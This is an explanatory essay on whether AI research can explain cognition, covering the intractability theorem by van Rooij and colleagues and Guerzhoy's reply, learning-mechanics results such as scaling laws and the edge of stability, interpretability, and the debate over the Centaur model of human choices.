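Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, the second method would take a computer about 40 trillion years.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". For example, finding a school timetable without clashes may be very hard, but checking one is easy. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though this is unproven. If they are right, NP-hard problems are intractable.

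Mathematicians usually show that a new problem is hard by a reduction, a proof that anyone with a fast method for the new problem could also solve an old one already known to be hard. The old problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The problem is to decide, from examples that each pair a string of digits with a 0 or 1, which of two cases holds. Either some short, fast program predicts the 0 or 1 correctly every time, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

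The two possibilities can be hard to tell apart because a simple rule can scramble its input so thoroughly that the results look random. Trying every short program is infeasible, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ programs only 100 binary digits long.

Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method, M, and use it as follows.

1. They give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the 0s and 1s as behaviours.
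2. M returns a program, and they test it on fresh examples.
3. They repeat this many times and keep the program that scores best. If M finds a good program in only one run out of 100, the chance that 500 runs all miss is less than 1 per cent.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, they answer that a perfect program exists. If it does not, they answer that none does.

The answer is almost always right. If a perfect program exists, M sometimes finds one that beats chance, so repeated runs will almost certainly find one. If no short program beats chance, M cannot find one in any number of runs. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist.

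### What they concluded

Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that anything engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one whole human ability such as language or reasoning. They held that existing systems must go wrong in exponentially many situations, and that anyone who considers one very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

They also denied that engineers could get round the theorem by modelling one ability at a time. If engineers could do that and then quickly put the parts together, they would have a fast method for modelling the whole mind, which the theorem rules out. But this argument rules out only the quick assembly, so somebody might still model language or vision separately.

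Their claim about testing is hard to refute, since any likeness that survives the tests counts as a sign that the tests were weak. It also conflicts with the low bar they set. A random string of letters is almost never a reply that a person might give to a question, but a current language model's reply usually is, so engineers have far exceeded the bar for conversations of ordinary size. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that their theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit. But then it does not settle what engineers can do at any particular size, including the sizes people actually meet.

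### Guerzhoy's reply

A more basic objection is that nothing in the proof's mathematics describes human behaviour. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), a reply to the paper, Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto replaced "human-like behaviour" with "the right label for a photograph in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled pictures. The same steps then prove that no method can learn to label ImageNet, although a trained network had learned to do this well by 2012.

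A defender might say that the network succeeded at a task that is intractable in general. Guerzhoy therefore gave an even simpler task, learning to classify pictures by whether their average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. If the argument were valid, it would prove that this task cannot be learned, but it certainly can.

Guerzhoy traced the fault in the proof to its use of D for two different distributions. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human situations and behaviours. In the reduction, D is the distribution of the examples M receives from Hirahara's Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which can follow almost any pattern. Ingenia needs a method that works on human data, and such a method might fail completely on Hirahara's examples. The contradiction arises only if M has to work on every distribution, and the full proof in van Rooij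 and colleagues' appendix does require that.

Guerzhoy wrote that the proof is sound with that requirement, but that it then shows only that no method can learn every pattern a fast program could produce. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. It does not rule out learning a particular pattern, such as a human language.

Human behaviour has much more structure than an arbitrary pattern. Chess moves, for example, have to obey the rules of chess. Guerzhoy compared ignoring this structure to a well-known mistake about SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied. SAT is NP-hard in general but easy when each condition involves only two variables, so one has to examine a particular SAT problem before calling it hard.

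Van Rooij and colleagues claimed that the true difficulty could only be greater than they estimated, because they gave Ingenia so many advantages. Guerzhoy replied that they also made the task harder by asking for a method that works on everything, so their estimate is not a lower limit.

### Whether anyone could repair the proof

Guerzhoy considered several ways to rescue the theorem and found an obstacle to each. One defence, which he attributes partly to van Rooij, is that the proof allows only distributions that a reasonably fast process could generate, and the human brain is presumably such a process. But this restriction still admits behaviour produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is generally like that.

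A repaired proof would also need an exact definition of "human-like", because reducing a problem to one about human behaviour requires a formal description of the distribution of that behaviour.

Another possible repair is to point to a part of human behaviour that no method can learn, since people can follow procedures, including scrambling ones, with pen and paper. Guerzhoy's example is a person who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret list of random digits used once. No system could learn to predict the encrypted text without the pad, but no human onlooker could either, so the failure is uninteresting. If the data include the person's intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow suggests in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that learning systems cope with complex data by using probability, so scrambled data also need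 not defeat them. A system that treats the encrypted text as random digits has missed the cause, but its output will look much like the person's.

The last obstacle is inductive bias, meaning the patterns that a learning system favours before it has seen any data. No system is best on every possible problem, but some suit particular problems very well. The network that succeeded on ImageNet looked for the same small features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because the same object can appear anywhere in them. A system might have biases that suit human behaviour, and a proof that such behaviour is impossible to learn would have to rule this out.

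These objections do not show that engineers will succeed. Guerzhoy acknowledged that nobody has proved human behaviour is learnable, and van Rooij and colleagues were right that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. But their theorem does not bear on whether engineers can build it.

Two years later, Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) added an argument from evolution. If no physical process can feasibly produce creatures that use language as people do, then the appearance of human beings was an exponentially unlikely accident. This counts against the broad claim that making minds is intractable, but it gives engineers little reason to expect success, because evolution took place across a whole planet over billions of years.

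Van Rooij and Guest do not appear to have answered Guerzhoy in print. The preprint of their short 2026 article for psychologists, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the theorem as an established result and does not cite his reply. In it, they write that the sun will die before anyone creates human-level AI by machine learning.

### Tide tables

Their article also makes arguments that do not depend on the theorem, the best known of which is a comparison with the tides. People could predict tides long before they could explain them by the pull of the moon, and sailors still use tables that list the height of the water by date and time. Van Rooij and Guest point out that nobody thinks these tables explain the tides. They argue that a huge table of what people do in each situation would not explain human behavior either, and neither would a system that compresses such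 a table and guesses the missing entries. They count language models among such systems. Guest says in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* that some people nevertheless claim AI models do what tide tables cannot.

An explanation helps us predict what will happen when conditions change. A tide table for a port becomes unreliable if engineers build a barrier across the estuary, but somebody who knows how gravity and the shape of the sea bed move water can estimate the new tides before the barrier goes up. Similarly, even a perfect record of what people do would be an unreliable guide to what they would do in new conditions.

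But the history of the tides also shows how prediction can help people find an explanation. High water comes about 50 minutes later each day, as the moon does, and people who kept records could see the connection centuries before Newton explained it. The tables gave Newton a pattern to explain. Later theory improved the tables, and modern ones combine past measurements at a port with the known rhythms of the moon and sun. Similarly, an accurate model of behaviour could help psychologists find the regularities their theories have to explain.

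Researchers can also change a trained network's parts and see what happens, which they cannot do with a printed table. The results will explain the network, but they will explain people only if the network works as people do. Van Rooij and Guest also argue that correlation does not prove a shared mechanism. A digital clock and an analogue clock show the same time, and someone could match parts of one with parts of the other, but they keep time in different ways. A model that produces the right behaviour is therefore one candidate among many, like the rival programs for the Tower of Hanoi.

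This argument applies equally to theories that psychologists write by hand, which van Rooij and colleagues accept remain conjectures. It therefore gives no reason to prefer a written theory to a trained network on fit alone. The advantage of a written theory is that people can see what it assumes and work out its consequences.

Van Rooij and Guest also distinguish abilities from tasks. Psychologists study an ability such as reasoning by setting tasks, but a model that performs the tasks may not have the ability. The pronoun programs of 2019, for example, could do little else. This warning is sound for narrow systems but has less force against the much broader models of 2026, although their abilities may still differ from the ones people use.

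Their further claim, that nobody can automate cognitive science, is less convincing. It rests partly on proofs that generating theories is intractable. But people do generate theories, so intractability in general does not rule out success in particular cases, and it gives no reason to think machines must fail where people succeed.

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists draw almost the opposite lesson from current AI. *The New Associationism* (2026) grants that AI systems differ profoundly from people in how they train and work, but contains a more modest argument for using them as models of human learning. The argument concerns what would follow about how people learn if these systems turned out to be useful models. Van Rooij and Guest would reject that condition, but they allow simulations that show how something could possibly happen. A network that learns grammar from text alone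 is a simulation of this kind. It shows that text contains enough information to learn grammar from, even if children learn it quite differently.

### What a proof can do for a theory

Formal results have improved theories of cognition without anyone building a mind, and the failure of the Ingenia theorem does not affect those results. People have limited time and limited brains, so a theory cannot credit them with calculations that would take millions of years. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls this the Tractable Cognition thesis, and it already rules out some simple accounts of good decisions. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* reports that the general problem of choosing a rational action has intractable special cases. Someone with 20 possible errands has more than a million sets of errands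 to choose from, and the value of one errand may depend on which others they do. People decide in seconds, so they cannot be comparing all the sets.

Iris van de Pol, van Rooij and Jakub Szymanik used the same idea in 2018 to study how people reason about one another's beliefs. Suppose Anna sees Ben put his keys in a drawer, and Carla moves them while he is out. Anna knows Ben will look in the drawer. Beliefs can also nest, as when Carla thinks Anna expects Ben to be annoyed. Many researchers suspected that this nesting makes the reasoning hard.

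The three wrote the task in a logic that tracks what each person considers possible after each event, and proved that the task is intractable in general. They found that it becomes tractable if both the number of events and the number of ways each might have gone are limited, but not if only the depth of nesting is. The possibilities multiply with each uncertain event. If each event could have gone two ways as far as somebody present knows, ten events leave up to 1,024 possibilities to track, and thirty can leave more than a billion.

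Like the Ingenia theorem, this result concerns the worst case, and it holds only for the task as the logic describes it. But van de Pol and colleagues used the proof to correct an explanation of why the task is hard, and did not conclude that people cannot reason about other minds or that machines never will. The proof also suggests an experiment comparing how much people struggle when a story has more layers of belief with how much they struggle when it has more events that some characters missed.

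## The view that trained networks are themselves the thing to study

Van Rooij and Guest think trained networks explain little about human minds. Researchers who hold the newest of the five positions want to explain the networks themselves instead. These networks converse, write software and prove theorems, but nobody designed their workings in detail, so the researchers study them as a biologist would study an unfamiliar animal.

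The longest argument for this position is *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), in which Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues set out evidence that a mathematical theory of trained networks is beginning to emerge. (Jamie Simon, who works at Berkeley and the company Imbue, is not Herbert Simon.) Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. The researchers call the theory learning mechanics, because mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects, and training moves a network's numbers towards better values.

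### Complex but not hidden

Training begins with a network whose numbers are mostly random. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's answers are on some examples. The gradient measures how much the loss would rise if each number rose slightly, and the training procedure, gradient descent, moves every number a little the other way:

new value = old value − η × gradient

Here η is the step size, which engineers call the learning rate. A computer repeats this step many thousands of times.

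Researchers know a network's layout, its training data, its loss and the rule for each training step. They can also record every number at every moment and rerun the training with one thing changed, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Jamie Simon and colleagues therefore hold that a theory is hard to find because training is complex, not because it is hidden. Billions of numbers affect one another, each step depends on all the earlier ones, and nobody has a simple description of the data. In *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a researcher who works on similar problems observes that deep learning reverses the usual order in physics. Physicists found Newton's laws before the deeper theory of relativity, whereas deep learning researchers already have the lowest-level law.

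Knowing a system's lowest-level law explains little by itself. Someone who knew how every molecule in a kettle moved would still need the idea of temperature to work out when the water would boil. Jamie Simon and colleagues are looking for similar ideas about trained networks.

They list seven things they want from the theory. It should start from the equations of training rather than convenient assumptions, make exact mathematical statements, and give predictions that simple experiments can check. It should cover the course of training, the network's internal patterns and its final numbers in one account, without trying to describe every detail. It should be simple enough to be illuminating. It should help engineers, for example by sparing them much of the trial and error in setting up a training run. Its users should know where it stops working. No result so far meets all seven criteria.

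Their evidence comes from five lines of research:

- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Very large networks become easier to describe as they grow, much as a gas obeys a simple law because it has so many molecules.
- A few measurements of real networks follow simple equations.
- Theorists can explain some of the settings that engineers used to find by trial and error.
- Networks with different designs and different data end up alike in several ways, which suggests that they share causes.

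Theorists who let the width of a network grow without limit, scaling its initial parameters in the usual way, were surprised to find that it could fit its data while its parameters barely moved. They call this lazy training. When they scaled the output down further, the network reorganised itself around the structure of the task, which they call rich training. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed the difference in 2019 by training a network of 200 neurons to imitate one with three. With a large multiplier on the output, the loss fell but the 200 neurons hardly changed, whereas with a small multiplier they gathered around the directions of the three, so a falling loss does not show that a network has found the structure in its data.

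The work on settings has had the most practical use. When engineers widen a network in the standard way, the best step size shrinks, so they have to search for it again at every size. Greg Yang and colleagues found a way to scale the network that keeps the best step size nearly constant. Engineers can then find it on a small network, which costs less to train, and use it on a large one.

### Scaling laws

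The best-known regularity in deep learning links a language model's loss to its size. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. If it always gave the right token a probability of 0.1, its loss would be about 2.3.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, on plenty of text. They found that the loss followed a power law:

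loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

where N is the number of adjustable numbers, leaving out the ones that encode the vocabulary. For a model with 100 million the formula gives 2.83, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 17 for the right token. For a billion it gives 2.38, or about one in 11. Doubling the size always multiplies the loss by about 0.95, so anyone who wanted to halve the loss would need a model about 9,000 times as large.

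Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that this could not go on for ever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives its constants as

loss = 1.693 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.339 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.285

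where D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the part of the loss that no model could remove, and the other two shrink as the model and its training text grow.

Companies used such formulas to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on a bigger model or more text, since the computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to N × D. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, and the formula predicts a loss of 1.967 for it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens takes about as much computing to train, and its predicted loss is lower, at 1.920. Hoffmann and colleagues trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The formula had been fitted only to far smaller models, but it correctly predicted which of the two would do better before Chinchilla was built.

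Later researchers checked the forecasts more carefully. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports that a power law fitted to models of up to 4 billion parameters predicted the loss of larger models with an average error of 1.34 per cent, compared with 0.79 per cent for a more flexible curve that is not a power law. *Skaling* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula is inaccurate at the extremes of model size and amount of data because it treats the two as independent. Adding one exponent that links them reduces the forecast error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

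The constants are less certain than the forecasts. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent for model size as 0.076, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it as 0.339. The estimates differ mostly because the earlier formula had no floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) showed that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its real size. The floor is also uncertain, since the research group Epoch AI refitted the Chinchilla data and got 1.817 instead of 1.693. The difference of 0.124 is larger than model size's entire contribution to Chinchilla's loss, which is 0.085.

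### Where the exponents come from

A theory of learning ought to predict the exponents before anyone trains a model. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* says that their exact values hardly matter, but that an exponent is a single number that depends on the data, the network and the training procedure together. Someone who could calculate it would probably understand all three correctly.

Most theorists have looked for the answer in the data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from two measurements of a body of text: how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens as they get further apart, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the reader sees more of the preceding text.

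1. The link between tokens n places apart shrinks in proportion to 1/n^β.
2. The random noise in a sample of P tokens shrinks in proportion to 1/√P.
3. A network can learn a link only if it stands out from the noise, so its reach, the largest n it can use, grows in proportion to P^(1/2β).
4. The avoidable part of the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n^γ as the reach grows, and therefore in proportion to 1/P^(γ/2β).

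Cagnetta and colleagues measured β as 0.88 and γ as 0.325 for a collection of simple children's stories. A network then needs about 3.4 times as much text to double its reach, and doubling it removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss. The predicted exponent is 0.325 ÷ 1.76, or 0.185, for the stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both predictions were consistent with the loss curves of networks trained from scratch, without any adjustment to fit them. But the networks were small, with a reach of only a few tens of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues do not know whether the argument holds for commercial models, which read more than 100,000 tokens at a time.

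In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue nearly the opposite, that the exponents come from general features of the networks and hardly depend on the data. A language model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere. The error from this interference is proportional to 1/width, and another error is proportional to 1/depth. The network's size, counted in parameters, is proportional to width² × depth. Doubling both width and depth therefore makes the network eight times as large and halves both errors, so the exponent for size is one third. Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.339, which is close to this prediction.

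Barkeshli and colleagues ran experiments that challenge both camps. They trained small networks on random walks, in which a marker moves between points that are linked at random. Such data contain no power laws, yet the loss still followed one, so power laws in the loss do not require power laws in the data. But when they trained networks on text from simpler and simpler artificial sources, the exponent for model size rose from about 0.5 on ordinary text to 0.98 on text generated from a table of word pairs. Liu and Gore would expect the exponent to stay the same. They can reply that they were describing large networks of sensible proportions, while the networks in these experiments had two layers. Training the same large networks on very different kinds of text could settle whether the exponent changes.

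### Training at the edge of stability

Another regularity concerns the step size, and it begins with a piece of school algebra. Suppose a network had a single adjustable number x, with loss ½cx². The loss is a bowl with its lowest point at x = 0, and c is its curvature, so a larger c means a steeper, narrower bowl. The gradient is cx, and one step of gradient descent gives

new x = x − ηcx = (1 − ηc)x

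Every step therefore multiplies x by 1 − ηc. If c = 10 and x starts at 1, a step size of 0.05 gives a multiplier of 0.5, and x shrinks smoothly to zero. With a step size of 0.19 the multiplier is −0.9, so x overshoots zero at every step, but by less each time. With 0.21 it is −1.1, the overshoots grow, and after 50 steps x is about 117. For a given step size η, x converges if the curvature c is below 2/η and diverges if it is above.

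A real network has billions of numbers, and its loss curves more in some directions than in others. Its sharpness is the curvature in the most curved direction. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks of three designs to classify small photographs, using every example at every step, and tracked the sharpness. It rose during training until it reached 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovered at or just above that value. This happened at every step size they tried. With a step size of 0.02, the sharpness should stop rising near 100, and with 0.01, near 200. They called this the edge of stability. By the algebra of the bowl, the networks should have been about to blow up, but their loss kept falling over the long run.

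Unlike a bowl, a real loss has curvature that varies from place to place. Suppose the loss is ½cx² again, but training adjusts c as well as x. The gradient for c is ½x², which is never negative, so training never raises c, and it lowers c most when x is bouncing widely. Once c falls below 2/η, the bounces die down. Alex Damian and colleagues showed in 2022 that something similar happens in general. Overshooting in the sharpest direction pushes the network towards flatter regions, while training otherwise tends to make it sharper, and the two effects balance when the sharpness is near 2/η.

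Cohen and colleagues have since found that the whole path of training looks like a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature, plus oscillations, and their equations closely match what real networks do. This counts as an explanation because anyone who changes the step size can predict how the sharpness will change. But nobody knows why sharpness rises in realistic networks, and the theory is less complete for the small batches of examples and modified procedures that companies use to train large models.

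### What a deep linear network learns first

Scaling laws and the edge of stability began as measurements that theorists then tried to explain, whereas deep linear networks began as mathematics. Such a network multiplies its input by one table of numbers after another, without the nonlinear steps that let ordinary networks represent complicated relations. Several layers can therefore represent only what a single layer could, but they learn it differently.

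In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed how. They broke the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with a strength s. In a network with two layers, each layer contributes a factor to each pattern, u and v, and the network has learned the pattern when a = uv has reached s. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, u grows at the rate v(s − a) and v at the rate u(s − a). If the two start equal, then

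rate of change of a = 2a(s − a)

Because of the factor a on the right, a pattern grows very slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as a approaches s. The network also learns stronger patterns first. If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at a = 0.001, the network has half learned the strong one after 1.04 units of time, when it has learned less than 1 per cent of the weak one. It takes 3.45 units to half learn the weak one. In a network with one layer, the rate is just s − a, and both patterns, starting from zero, are half learned at the same time. The order therefore depends on the network's depth as well as on the data.

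A network learning the properties of animals and plants should learn to tell the two groups apart first, because they differ in many properties and so form a strong pattern. A robin and a canary differ in only a few, so the network should pick up that distinction later, and rather suddenly. Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli proposed in 2019 that children learn broad categories before narrow ones for the same reason.

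Saxe's equations hold only for standardised inputs and carefully chosen starting values, and linear networks have little practical use. But ordinary networks, like linear ones, often learn simple functions before complicated ones. According to Jamie Simon and colleagues, theorists have solved several special cases of nonlinear networks but have no general method for them. *A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics* (2025), an introduction for newcomers, describes the field's successes as "notable but few".

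### Physics and biology

Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify what a particular network has learned, which none of these results does. Its researchers look inside a trained network for features, which are internal patterns that stand for something, and for circuits, which are the connections by which some features produce others. Jamie Simon and colleagues propose a division of labour in which learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning, interpretability its biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality its psychology. They compare these three to Marr's levels.

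*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, gives a good example of the biology. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the year before, to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. So a system trained to predict one token at a time had selected its rhyme in advance and built the line to reach it. The researchers also wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

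Interpretability researchers rely on assumptions that they mostly cannot prove, and Jamie Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to test them. Researchers assume, for example, that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, that a circuit sits in an identifiable part of the network, that each feature matters for only a few inputs, and that large abilities are built out of smaller, separate ones. Learning mechanics might also explain how circuits form, as evolution explains how organs do. Interpretability research in turn gives theorists findings to explain, and they have already worked on several, including the wave-like patterns that networks form when they learn certain kinds of arithmetic.

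*Quick paper review* doubts that the physics has contributed much to this partnership. It argues that the theory's one notable practical success is its rules for scaling up step sizes, which engineers could have found by experiment or from simple toy models. Engineers who train language models told the reviewer that the rest had not been useful to them. The review adds that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the procedure that any given network has learned, so even if it succeeds it will not be a theory of deep learning as a whole. This last objection seems right, and Jamie Simon and colleagues would largely accept it, since they say their theory cannot answer questions of meaning by itself. The objection about practical use matters less to people with the scientific aim, who want to know why training works whether or not the answer is useful to engineers.

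### Learning machines and intelligence

A more serious objection to this position is that it explains learning machines but not intelligence. A network trained on random walks to learn which points are linked in a random graph obeys a power law much like a language model's, and nobody would call it intelligent. A scaling law therefore cannot explain what separates a system that understands a story from one that does not.

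A commenter on *Quick paper review* compares deep learning theory to a fact about brains. Each neuron that fires must, on average, cause about one other to fire, or activity would either die out or grow into a seizure. This is worth knowing, but it applies equally to a brain doing algebra and a brain watching television. The commenter thinks most successes of deep learning theory likewise concern how signals survive their passage through a network more than what the network computes with them.

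In *Without a theory of intelligence*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2026) lists questions that a theory of intelligence would have to settle: what the smallest thing is that could produce intelligence, whether people and machines share some ingredient, and whether intelligence is one quantity or several. The results above answer none of them. Kelly still expects artificial systems to help, as microscopes helped biologists, but he admits that there may be no general theory.

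Part of the objection depends on which scientific aim people have in mind. Someone who wants to explain human intelligence can fairly complain that the edge of stability has nothing to do with it. There is more reason to be interested if the aim is to explain how intelligence is possible in any system, because the most capable artificial systems were all trained by gradient descent, and an account of how it produced them would explain one way intelligence can arise. But that account would have to explain the systems' abilities, and at present it explains only the loss.

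### Whether networks converge

Jamie Simon and colleagues offer the better reply that different networks seem to end up with similar internal structure. If they do, what they learn depends mainly on the world they learn about, and a theory of what they learn might apply to any learner, including a human. For example, image generators of quite different designs, trained on the same pictures, produced nearly identical images when started from the same random noise.

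No neuron in one network corresponds to any particular neuron in another, so in 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared networks by their neighbourhoods. They gave photographs to vision models and the captions to language models, listed each item's nearest neighbours inside each model, and counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. A neighbour is shared if, for example, photographs of a beach and a harbour are close together in the vision model and their captions are close together in the language model. Better language models had neighbourhoods that matched those of the vision models more closely, even though the language models were trained only on text. Vision models trained on pictures with captions matched the language models more closely than other vision models did. Huh and colleagues suggested that all such models are approaching a single representation of reality.

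The trend is real on Huh and colleagues' measure, but the amount of agreement was small. The best match scored about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect, and they left open whether that reflects a strong resemblance obscured by noise or a weak one. Other researchers found in 2026 that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure of similarity. Most of these models also learned from overlapping parts of the internet by similar procedures, which could explain some of the agreement.

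Brains did not learn from the internet, so a resemblance between networks and brains would be stronger evidence, and researchers have found some. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a code that describes each natural photograph with only a few active elements. These elements turned out to respond to edges at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do. Networks trained on photographs develop edge detectors as well. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better its internal activity predicted the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, although they had not trained the networks on brain data.

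Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that such predictions are a poor guide to how alike the two systems are. The usual tests use ordinary photographs, in which many properties vary together, so a network can predict a neuron's response from an object's texture even when the neuron is responding to its shape. Psychologists separate these properties in controlled experiments, and the networks did badly on those. Shown a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people mostly say "cat", while many networks of that period said "elephant".

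The evidence for convergence is therefore strongest where the structure of the data largely determines what a learner finds. Photographs are full of edges, so any system that has to describe them compactly will probably find edges useful. This explanation is at Marr's top level, which concerns what the task requires, and it applies to monkeys as well as machines. For reasoning and planning, which are closer to what most people mean by intelligence, nobody has comparable evidence that networks and brains arrive at the same solution.

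## Whether a model that predicts human behaviour explains it

Networks do not reliably come to resemble people on their own, so some researchers have trained one to behave as people do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presented Centaur, a language model that predicts volunteers' choices in psychology experiments better than the models psychologists wrote to explain those choices. Newell and Simon wanted a theory of thinking to identify processes as well as predict performance, and the argument about Centaur is over whether it identifies the processes.

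### Ten million choices

Newell complained in the 1970s that psychologists tested their theories one experiment at a time, and he later called for unified theories of the whole mind. Binz and colleagues thought a single model that could predict behaviour in any experiment would be a step towards such a theory. They compiled a dataset, Psych-101, from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. It records each person's session as text, beginning with the instructions and then listing every button the person pressed and the result, such as how many points a slot machine gave.

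They started from Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, and fine-tuned it, which means they trained the finished model further on new data. They left the original numbers unchanged and added about 105 million new ones, or 0.15 per cent of the total. Training adjusted only the new numbers and counted only the model's errors on the human choices. It took about five days on one graphics chip.

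For the main test, they trained on data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and predicted the choices of the rest. They scored each model by its loss on the choices people made, the same −ln(p) average that scaling laws describe. A lower loss is better, and guessing at random between two buttons would give 0.69. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101.

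| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.64 for the choice the person made, and a score of 0.56 corresponds to 0.57. Centaur predicted choices better than the psychologists' models in every familiar experiment but one. The comparison is slightly unfair to the psychologists' models, because Binz and colleagues fitted each of them with one set of values for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit each person separately.

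The two-step task comes up often in the dispute. The participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30 per cent of the time. There the participant picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure, and the odds of treasure change slowly. Someone who simply repeats successful choices will take the same ship again after finding treasure. Someone who keeps the flight odds in mind will switch ships if the treasure followed a rare flight, because the other ship is more likely to return to that planet. A newer version of the story replaced the spaceships with magic carpets.

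Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play whole games by itself. In one slot-machine task it earned about as much as people did, 54.1 points against 52.8. In the two-step task, some of its runs repeated choices that had been rewarded, others used the flight odds, and others did both, as people do. In another test it predicted the moves of human players 64 per cent of the time but those of an artificial player only 35 per cent, and people showed the same gap. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this meant Centaur had picked up something important about human cognition. A model that had learned only the statistics of human moves would probably show the gap too.

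According to *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025), the 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition. In the published version, Binz and colleagues called it a step towards a unified theory and left the theory itself to future research, but most of their critics deny that it is such a step.

### Whether Centaur uses the experiment

Someone who has pressed the left button nine times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage over psychologists' models came from patterns like this. Centaur still beat those models when Xie and Zhu removed all information about the task from its input.

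Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. When Liu and Ding removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the choices, Centaur still beat those models on two.

The J test is the weakest evidence, though it sounds the most damning. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the rest of the text still showed the participant pressing other buttons, so a good predictor would infer that the person was ignoring the order. Centaur also did best on every task when the text was intact, so it was using some of the information Liu and Ding removed. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*,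 thought they had shifted the burden of proof without refuting the wider programme.

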